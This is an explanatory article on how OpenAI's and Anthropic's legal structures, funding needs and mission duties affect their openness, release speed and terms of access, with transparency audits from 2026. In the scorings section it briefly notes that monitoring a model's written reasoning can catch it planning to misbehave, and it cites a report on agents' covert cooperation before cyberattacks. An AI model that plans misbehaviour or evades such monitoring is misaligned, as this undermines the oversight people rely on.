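# Commercial incentives and mission-driven transparency at AI labs, and what they mean for users' access

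## How AI labs came to combine a public mission with investors' money

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say their purpose is to benefit humanity, and some have written that purpose into their legal form. They also raise very large sums from investors who expect a return. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research group and is now a for-profit company controlled by a foundation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has had a public purpose since it started in 2021, and in November 2026 it carried out the largest stock market listing on record. Google DeepMind states a similar aim and belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. Critics, lawyers and the companies' own leaders disagree about how this combination affects the labs' openness, how fast they build, and the terms on which people can use their systems.

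### Making and selling a frontier model

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. To train a language model, the lab first runs an enormous amount of text and computer code through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that predicts each fragment of text from what came before. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make later predictions more accurate. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and the final numbers are the model's weights. Further training, on good sample answers and on tasks with checkable results, turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

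Anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can run the model without the lab, so labs that sell access tend to keep the weights of their best models private. An open-weights model is one whose trained weights the lab lets anyone download, with or without information about the training. A system card is a document that a lab publishes with a model to report its tests, known risks and safeguards. A lab can release open weights without a system card, or vice versa.

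Most frontier labs sell access to models that run on computers the labs own or rent. Consumers use the models through a chat app, free within limits or for a monthly fee. Programmers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers, and they usually pay by the amount of text sent and received. Charges by use made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

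Each answer takes computing power, so a lab pays for chips when it trains a model and pays again whenever somebody uses it. Of the roughly $17 billion that Anthropic spent on operations in those six months, Franzen puts computing and infrastructure at $8.95 billion, against $3.15 billion for staff. Revenue was $16.3 billion, which left an operating loss of $693 million. (The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but most of that came from the rising accounting value of notes that convert into shares, as its own valuation went up. It was not money spent on running Claude.)

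A lab that close to breaking even still needs outside capital because it has to reserve data centres and chips years before it knows what customers will pay. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals about thirteen years of revenue at the pace of its third quarter, when it took in $17.0 billion. Some of these contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it leaves idle, while many of its customers have made no long-term commitment to buy.

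Waiting is also expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost it far more than comparable multi-year ones. Rijo reports that the company named this as a main reason it went from an operating profit back to a loss. A lab that wants capacity at a tolerable price therefore needs a lot of cash, or backers whom suppliers trust.

### OpenAI: from donations to shares

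OpenAI was founded in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which may earn money but may not distribute profit to owners, and whose assets must serve its purpose. OpenAI (2015) explained that it chose this form because research "free from financial obligations" could focus on a good outcome for everyone. The founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. They do not seem to have planned for the sums AI labs now spend. At the rate Anthropic spent on computing in early 2026, the whole pledge would have lasted about three weeks.

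By March 2019 OpenAI had changed its plan. It explained that the most striking AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computers and staff (OpenAI, 2019). A nonprofit cannot sell investors a share of future profit, so OpenAI set up a commercial arm, OpenAI LP, with what it called a capped-profit structure. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the new company. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their money, so a $10 million stake could return at most $1 billion. Board members with a financial interest could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

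Microsoft said in July 2019 that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. That October Altman, by then chief executive, told a conference that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Fortune, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*, 2019). OpenAI then had about 100 employees in its commercial arm and did not intend to sell much. In its March announcement, it had put off commercial products and said it would work out how to make a return after building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, well before the question of how to make a return was settled.

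The cap had made OpenAI's fundraising possible, but it eventually became an obstacle. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had agreed to invest $40 billion, but half of that depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to transfer the business to a public benefit corporation (PBC) and have the nonprofit do separate charitable work. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those it affects and a stated public benefit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, resisted the plan.

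The negotiations produced a compromise on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, now OpenAI Group PBC, and a committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release on safety grounds. The cap on returns is gone. The Foundation holds 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft holds 27%. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, published a detailed comparison of the old structure, the 2024 proposal and the result in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It counted 20 concessions that the attorneys general had won and judged the result much better than the proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission.

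Whether the public came out ahead financially is less clear. Not For Private Gain reports that under the old terms the nonprofit had about 2% of the equity plus all profit above the caps. It now has a far larger share but no claim to profit above a cap. It also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. If OpenAI becomes merely very profitable, the nonprofit probably does better under the new terms. If OpenAI earns the enormous sums its founders had in mind in 2019, the old terms might have been worth more. Outsiders can't settle the question while the size of the warrant is undisclosed.

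OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. In June 2026 it filed preliminary paperwork for a public offering, but Altman said in September that it had put the plan off, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a PBC, without first forming a nonprofit. Its stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing US law requires before a company offers shares to the public, describes two further safeguards against ordinary shareholder control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors, and a special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other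 matters. People who buy the listed shares have a claim on the company's profits but very little say in how it earns them.

Those shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described Anthropic as the first major AI lab to go public. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Anthropic's IPO brought in about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, according to final figures the company published the next day (Anthropic, 2026). About $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale, bringing the total to $119.5 billion.

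Many press reports put the IPO at $81.3 billion because they appeared before the banks that ran the sale used their option to buy extra shares. Elon Musk's SpaceX held the previous record with its June 2026 offering, which came to $85.7 billion including extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

Anthropic did not need the money from its listing to pay its current bills. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that, according to the registration statement, the company had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it. Its commitments to suppliers more likely explain why it sought the money. Three of those suppliers, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, also invested in the private sale. Google's position is the oddest of the three, since it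 owns a competing lab and Anthropic has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud.

Google DeepMind has no outside investors of its own. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Google's parent, Alphabet, funds the work, largely from advertising revenue. Google DeepMind's leaders speak of building AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, much as their rivals do, but Alphabet is not a public benefit corporation and no foundation controls it. Google DeepMind therefore has a mission but no mission duty, meaning a legal obligation on an organisation's leaders to serve a stated public purpose, whether above profit or alongside it.

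### Four claims about cause and effect

Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its earnings, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the listing to take as long as safety requires and not to give in to business or political pressure. Both men were predicting how money and duty will affect a company's choices. People who argue about the labs often make similar predictions, and four are common enough to be worth testing.

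These causal claims are hard to test. The ideal experiment would compare two identical labs after giving only one of them a stronger duty, but no such pair exists. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ in age, customers and leadership as well as in legal form. OpenAI changed its legal form twice, but between 2019 and 2025 it also grew from a small research group into a mass-market business, so a simple before-and-after comparison would confuse the effects of legal form with those of growth. Individual decisions with reasons on record are usually better evidence.

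One claim is that stronger mission duties would make labs more transparent about training and how they manage risk. Transparency here means giving outsiders true information about how a model was made, what risks it carries and how the lab is run. Directors who must serve the public would supposedly publish things that a profit-seeking board would hold back, and officials who enforce the duty could demand information. The claim would be more plausible if a lab published more after its duty grew stronger while rivals under the same disclosure laws did not. It would be less plausible if labs without such a duty were equally open, or if disclosure rose and fell with competition whatever a lab's legal form.

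The best evidence that the same duties slow development would be a lab postponing a training run or release, despite significant harm to itself, because people who had that power through the mission decided to. A delay caused by a chip shortage or fear of lawsuits would not support the claim, since any company might do the same. If labs with mission duties keep pace with those without, that would be evidence against it. A mission might even speed up development. In 2019 OpenAI presented its decision to scale faster than planned as a service to the mission, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the Foundation's warrant, which pays off only if the company grows tenfold in time, gives the nonprofit itself a reason to prefer speed.

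The third claim is that market logic, meaning only the pursuit of revenue, produces tiered access. Users get different models, limits or features depending on payment, verified identity or official approval.

 

Labs may also limit access for reasons other than profit. Computing power is scarce, so even a charity running a popular model would have to ration it. Some models could also be dangerous if misused, which gives a lab reason to vet users whatever it charges them. The case for a commercial motive would be stronger if access tiers followed customers' willingness to pay, even where serving them costs the same, and weaker if the tiers followed cost or risk.

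The last claim is that commercial incentives lock users in to one provider. A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time, data or quality by moving to another provider. Lock-in occurs when these costs keep a user with a provider even though a rival's offer is better. A customer who stays because the product is the best available is not locked in. For the claim to hold, customers must stay despite a better offer, and providers' own choices must make leaving harder. Customers who spread their work over several providers, or leave within weeks of a rival's release, are evidence against it.

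Revenue figures alone rarely show whether customers stay because they like a product or because leaving is hard. Rijo notes that Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times what they had spent a year earlier. Either reason could explain that increase. Mowshowitz attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. If that is right, at least some customers were able to take their new spending elsewhere.

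## What a duty to a mission requires in law

The claims about openness and speed both depend on a mission duty making directors do things they would otherwise avoid. How far it does so varies with the lab's legal form. In the United States, a lab can be an ordinary corporation, a public benefit corporation (PBC), a PBC with a board controlled by a mission body, or a nonprofit. These forms differ in whom the directors must serve, who can sue them, and what the lab must publish.

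### Four degrees of duty

Ordinary corporations, such as Google DeepMind's owner Alphabet, have the lightest duty to a mission. Their directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders, and cannot openly run it for another purpose. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defensive measure that the two controlling stockholders of Craigslist, a classified-ads site, had adopted to protect its community-minded culture from eBay. The judge would not accept a policy that admittedly disregarded a for-profit company's financial value to its stockholders.

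In practice the rule rarely constrains directors. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest. A board can therefore spend heavily on safety if it can plausibly say that an accident would cost the company more. Normally only stockholders can sue directors for breach of duty. Securities law separately requires any company with listed shares, such as Alphabet, to publish its finances and main business risks. This requirement has applied to Anthropic since the November listing and does not yet apply to OpenAI in the same way. Because it exists to protect investors, a company has to disclose a danger to the public only if a reasonable investor would care about it.

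Delaware's PBC statute requires directors to balance investors, affected people and the public benefit, but it sets no weights or order of priority. Directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest can meet this duty very easily, because their decision stands unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Members of the public cannot enforce even this duty. Under the statute, directors owe people no duty merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Stockholders can sue over the balancing, though most of them profit when a PBC neglects the public. To sue, they must hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. At a listed company, $2 million worth of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offer price, this comes to about 24,100 shares, which a small fund could own. OpenAI is unlisted, so the 2% rule applies.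 The value of the Foundation's stake in October 2025 implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, so stockholders would need about $10 billion of stock to sue.

A PBC must also give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the standards for measuring this unless the charter imposes an outside standard. Not For Private Gain points out that Delaware does not require the company to show the statement to anyone else.

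The purpose can be vague, and a company can rewrite it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found in Anthropic's early corporate filings that the company in 2021 promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions of the purpose refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Neither wording would help a judge much in deciding whether the company should have released a particular model.

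A nonprofit has no stockholders whose interests its directors must weigh against its purpose. The directors must serve that purpose and may treat profit only as a means to it. The state attorney general supervises charities and can sue directors who misuse charitable assets. Fellow directors can usually sue too, but most donors and members of the public cannot. In California, the attorney general can authorise a private person to bring a case.

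Nonprofits publish more about themselves than PBCs have to. Most US charities file an annual tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read. It lists income, spending, grants and the pay of directors and top staff. The form doesn't cover what data a charity trained a model on or how the model behaved in safety tests, so charity law would let even an entirely nonprofit lab keep almost everything about its models private.

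In a hybrid of the PBC and the nonprofit, a body with a public mission chooses some or all of a PBC's directors. The PBC statute and its loose balancing test still apply, but investors no longer decide who does the balancing. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this form but give their mission bodies quite different powers.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI could not easily complete its 2025 restructuring over the objections of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise its nonprofit. California's attorney general set out conditions in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, and Delaware's did so in a statement of no objection the next day. Not For Private Gain's analysis quotes from both documents.

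The most important condition exempts safety and security decisions from the PBC balancing test. On these issues, the Delaware document requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". OpenAI had to write this rule into the company's charter. The rule covers everything that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board decides, as well as the company board's own safety and security decisions.

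Outside that category, the ordinary balancing applies. It would mostly cover prices, advertising and the terms of access to ChatGPT. It also covers lobbying, where a company's interests and the public's can easily diverge, and Not For Private Gain criticizes this. Some decisions are hard to classify. Moving computing power from safety research to a new product is arguably both a safety decision, in which the board may not consider revenue, and a budget decision, in which it may.

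The SSC oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the model falls below the risk thresholds at which OpenAI's own policy would call for a halt. Its chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The Foundation has a right to the information it needs for its mission, including access to the company's research, models and employees.

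These are strong powers on paper, though their exact limits are hard to know. The agreement requires the powers to match the committee's practice before the restructuring, but OpenAI had not published the September 2024 document that apparently describes that practice. Not For Private Gain also expressed doubt that part-time directors could oversee a company with thousands of employees unless the committee had its own full-time staff.

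The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can dismiss them. Stockholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that investors would use this power to remove directors who cared too much about the mission. With the shareholdings of October 2025, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have been difficult. Assuming one vote per share, if the Foundation voted its 26% against removal, about 90% of all the other shares would have had to vote in favour. Microsoft, with 27%, could then have blocked the removal by abstaining. However, new share sales dilute both stakes and make removal easier.

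Other conditions require openness, though they give the attorneys general much more access than they give the public. The company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which ordinary Delaware PBCs don't have to do. Its senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission committee twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights, and the attorneys general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine it.

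OpenAI also had to adopt its 2018 Charter as the principles for pursuing the company's mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. An attorney in the Delaware office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But the company's certificate of incorporation doesn't include the promise, and Not For Private Gain concludes that the promise does not legally bind the company.

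The weakest point is probably that the same people sit on both boards. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also on the company's board. The agreements gave the Foundation a year to have two directors who serve it alone, but in June 2026 Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, still described the two boards as nearly identical. A director on both may have to weigh investors' returns in one meeting and ignore them in the next. The attorneys general require these directors to attend annual training on their duties, which seems a modest remedy for such a basic conflict. If most of them put the company first, the Foundation's power to choose the company's board means little, because they would be choosing themselves.

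### Anthropic's shares and its trust

Anthropic never had a nonprofit parent, so it adopted the hybrid form without negotiating over charitable assets. It uses five classes of stock to separate claims on profits from control of the company.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One vote a share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
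| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The final prospectus gives the board seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general stockholder vote fills three and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) fills four. The founders' single share carries a majority of the general vote, so they can fill those three seats whatever the public investors want. Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, before the banks' extra shares, but have no ordinary vote. One of the LTBT's four seats needs an additional approval, so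 the trust can fill only three seats, a minority, on its own authority.

Each founder keeps a say in how the Class F share votes even after giving away 98% of their shares, and issuing more stock does not dilute the Class F share, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the share follows the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

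At that point the public stockholders would gain real influence over three seats, but slowly. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace the whole board in one year. The LTBT's share does not expire.

Trustees serve renewable one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive. The LTBT is meant to keep the board independent of investors, but its power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. This exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, which allows management to take part in nominating directors.

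In 2026 the trust added as trustees Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and then the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic (2026) presented Bernanke's role partly in terms of AI's effects on work and the economy. The other trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Mowshowitz described the LTBT as a good governance body that does not look like an AI safety body, which seems fair given these biographies. It is less obvious whether specialists in AI risk would choose better directors.

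The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, to the company's board in April. Jay Kreps left one of the trust's seats in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found that seat still empty on 7 October. For about five months, the trust's choices filled only three of the six occupied seats. The charter in force at the time let the company's chief executive break a tie, so the unfilled vacancy meant that the trust had in practice lost its control of the board on the mission's behalf.

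Outside parties can also limit the LTBT's power, but published accounts disagree about which ones. Before the listing, Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove its directors. The charter that loops examined contained no such override. It allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the LTBT and large majorities of several share classes agreed. The power to end the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

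Mowshowitz concluded from the October registration statement that the founders can overrule the LTBT if the employees join them. That would fit the new Class E stock, which gives employees a vote on what *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls specified protections. If Mowshowitz is right, the check on the trustees now lies mostly with people inside the company. Outside investors cannot use it alone, but the insiders own stock too, so they may use it much as outside investors would when a great deal of money is at stake.

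### A two-month delay under each form

Suppose a lab has finished a model that is expected to earn $500 million a month in profit, and its safety staff ask for two more months to study a dangerous capability. The delay would cost the lab about $1 billion, and more if customers switched to a rival.

The board of an ordinary corporation can agree to delay the release. It would cite possible lawsuits, regulation and damage to the brand, and a stockholder who sued over the lost profit would almost certainly lose. But the directors cannot safely say that the delay will leave stockholders worse off by any measure and that they chose it for the public's sake. If they release the model at once, the safety staff have no claim that the board betrayed a mission.

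The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may openly accept a real loss for stockholders to protect other people, and this permission is most of what the legal form adds. The form does not require them to delay a model's release when staff raise concerns. A board that studied those concerns and released the model anyway would very probably win if stockholders with enough shares to sue took it to court.

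At OpenAI the request should reach the SSC, which can order the delay itself. The $1 billion is legally irrelevant to the committee's decision. If the committee allowed the release because of the money, the attorneys general could act against the Foundation's directors, but only if they learned that this was the reason. Directors who want to release a model can usually find a safety argument, such as that wide use will reveal flaws sooner. Not For Private Gain therefore recommended that the attorneys general insist on written reasons, recorded when the decision is made.

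Anthropic's trustees cannot order a delay. The company's registration statement denies them authority over strategy and daily management, according to Popular AI, so the decision belongs to executives and the board, who must balance interests as in any PBC. The trustees could later replace directors whose judgment they distrusted, but the model would probably be in use by then, so they would influence the decision mainly through the threat of replacement. Anthropic's arrangement covers every kind of decision, since the LTBT chooses directors who vote on all of them, but OpenAI's is stricter on this question.

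A nonprofit's directors would have to decide only by what served its purpose, but they could still take the $1 billion into account. They could argue in good faith that the money would pay for safety research or keep the lab at the frontier, where it can influence others. Courts generally defer to nonprofit directors' honest judgments too. An attorney general would have a much easier case against directors who had released the model to enrich themselves.

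None of the four forms would, by itself, oblige the lab to tell the public that its safety staff had asked for more time. A tax return has no place to report such a request. OpenAI's annual report must describe progress toward the mission, but it could do so without mentioning the request. This weakens the claim that stronger mission duties produce openness, at least if the law is supposed to compel it. The duties keep officials and directors better informed, but what outsiders learn still depends largely on what those people choose to publish.

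### Whether the structures constrain anyone

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether their legal form affects what they do. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. The report concludes that all three follow the market and resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". They do so because they need capital, regardless of what is in their charters.

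That mechanism is plausible, and the history of OpenAI's profit cap supports it, but the conclusion goes further than the mechanism justifies. If the need for outside money were the only cause, Google DeepMind, which Alphabet funds largely from advertising, should have more freedom than its rivals to put its mission first. "Any tensions" is also a strong claim, since one costly decision that a lab made because of its mission would refute it. A release that followed a fair safety review doesn't show that the reviewers gave in to commercial pressure.

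Fried worries about the opposite danger, that mission directors will use their power and nobody can stop them. Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, call this the Ben & Jerry's risk. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced it would not renew the licence held by Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold pension holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion in total.

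The directors did not get what they wanted. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, and it later spun off its ice cream business. Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The dispute probably did not cause most of that fall, since Unilever warned three days after the announcement that rising costs would squeeze its profit margins, and its shares dropped the following January when investors learned of its bid for a large consumer healthcare business. The argument that the directors defeated their own purpose is better supported than the figure for investors' losses.

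Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman was back four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to go to Microsoft. Fried thinks the directors harmed both the investors and the cause of safety.

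The episode is a reason not to rely too heavily on legal powers. In 2023 the nonprofit had full control over OpenAI's management, more than the Foundation has now, but it still could not keep the chief executive out, because the staff could leave and a rich partner was ready to hire them. But dismissing a popular chief executive with little explanation is far more drastic than holding back a model for two months. Employees who would resign over the dismissal might well accept the delay, so a narrow veto could turn out to be more usable than full control.

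Fried prefers Anthropic's design because investors could end the trust, which would lead trustees to push the company in a certain direction without going too far. Mission advocates object to this kind of rule. Not For Private Gain counts stockholders' power to remove OpenAI's directors as a weakness, since a director who fears removal may give way when the mission is expensive. Both are probably right about the incentive, but they disagree about whether it is worse for a mission body to block a good product or to let a dangerous one through. Fried's preference may also need revising if Mowshowitz is right that, under the new rules, founders and employees now hold that check on the trustees.

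Defenders of OpenAI's settlement stress that the attorneys general kept enforceable commitments. Rob Bonta of California promised to watch closely whether OpenAI stays loyal to its charitable mission, and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware said her office was willing to go to court. Fried thinks the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023, but even he accepts that they have a mandate on safety and a veto. For that reason, he thought it would make little difference that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, a change critics objected to. He also suspects that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreements if the structure got in the way of a stock market listing. Fried and Reiter count only three companies so far with mission guardians who can override investors, which is too few to tell how such a body behaves under pressure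 over ten or twenty years.

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's original donors, also tried to enforce the mission by suing the company and Altman, claiming that they had abandoned the charitable purpose he had funded. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk, Gioino reports. Jury verdicts set no precedent, so this one did not establish that donors can never enforce a charity's mission. It also leaves open whether OpenAI's new structure honours the mission.

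The best-known attempt by a private person to hold OpenAI to its founding purpose failed at trial, whereas the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions without a trial. They remain by far the most likely enforcers. Both are elected, and neither the public nor OpenAI's safety staff can compel them to bring a case.

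## What transparency means and how much of it labs provide

The law lets labs withhold most facts about their models, so their voluntary disclosures are a better test of whether a mission makes a lab more open. Several groups have scored labs on these disclosures, and their results can look contradictory, partly because people use "open" and "transparent" for largely unrelated practices.

### Four practices that people confuse

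A lab can publish information about a model, release its weights, let chosen outsiders inspect it in confidence, or tell users about the product they are using, and it can do any one of these without doing the others.

Anyone can download and alter the weights of Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral. But *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the model against 24 requirements for disclosing how a lab carried out the main round of training on text, and it met only one. Nobody can tell from the weights which books or websites the lab used. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat passages from its training text, but not enough to recover the full list of sources. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, requires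 to call an AI system open source.

Writer, a US company that sells language models to businesses, keeps the weights of its Palmyra X5 model private but has said that its models cost about $7 million to $8 million to build, including $6 million for computing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found only one other company among thirteen that disclosed such a figure.

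Confidential inspection can leave the public with no information. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July 2026, it offered a preview only to "trusted partners". *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had asked for this limit to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. A later issue of the same newsletter, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026), reports that by mid-August the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but was keeping the document private. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the government tests for or what the results are.

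A company can also tell users a fair amount about a product and nothing about how it was made. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, publishes its terms of use, a log of changes and a list of permitted and prohibited uses. Wan and colleagues found that it had disclosed none of the 34 facts they looked for about the data, computing and other resources used to build its model.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) suggests calling a model open if its weights are public, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices.

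### Who the information is for

By November 2026 Anthropic had told investors a good deal about what it earned and owed, including how much computing it had committed to buy. Yet a year earlier, Wan and colleagues had found that Anthropic disclosed none of nine facts about the computing behind Claude 4, such as how long the final training run took or how much energy it used. Disclosures that tell investors a lot about a company's future computing bill can still leave a climate researcher with no figure for the energy that went into a particular model.

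Regulators often learn things that nobody else does. For example, the attorneys general have regular access to OpenAI's executives, but this adds nothing to what the public can read. A lab could serve the public quite well by keeping competent officials informed, and scores based on published information would not reflect this. Publication is therefore an incomplete measure of whether a mission duty works, though it seems a natural one because a mission is supposed to serve the public.

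Customers have more practical needs. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) asked people to imagine they were on a team choosing a model for a chatbot, and to rank the kinds of transparency they would value. The options included public information about training data, reports comparing the model's safety with that of others, and whether the model could cite sources or express how confident it was. Citations and expressions of confidence are product features, so a lab could provide both and still disclose nothing about itself.

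Researchers need the code and exact prompts to repeat a lab's tests, but these would mean little to most users. Of the thirteen companies that Wan and colleagues scored, only IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs had released the code and prompts for tests of what their models can do. By contrast, *Model Cards*, from the website Free Systems, turns labs' technical documents into trading cards so that people without a technical background can compare models and see gaps in the reporting.

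### Scorings from 2026

The newest scoring covers one narrow safety topic, the monitoring of the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A person or program reading that text can sometimes catch a model planning to misbehave. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), published in November, checks what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about such monitoring against five indicators. OpenAI was the first developer to report, in the system card of an ordinary release, how much access to the reasoning text improves monitoring. The choice of indicators was partly a matter of judgment, because two authors scored the candidates from 1 to 5 and defined only 1 and 5. The audit relies on system cards and published research, and the paper recommends that evaluators with deeper access repeat it.

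In October, Islam and Zaman published an audit of 41 model releases from 17 families, all with downloadable weights. The 27 releases that offered little besides weights met between 1 and 10 of the audit's 24 requirements. The 14 that also came with training code, and with the data or enough information to reproduce it, met between 14 and 18. The gap is partly a matter of definition, because releasing code and data placed a model in the more open group and also counted toward the requirements.

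In 24 comparisons of successive releases, the newer release scored lower on transparency 11 times and higher only 6 times. Scores for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell from 6 to 3 over several releases. An unchanged score can also hide lost disclosures. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, both scored 17, but the newer model's release included three new disclosures and omitted three earlier ones, including how much computing the final training run used.

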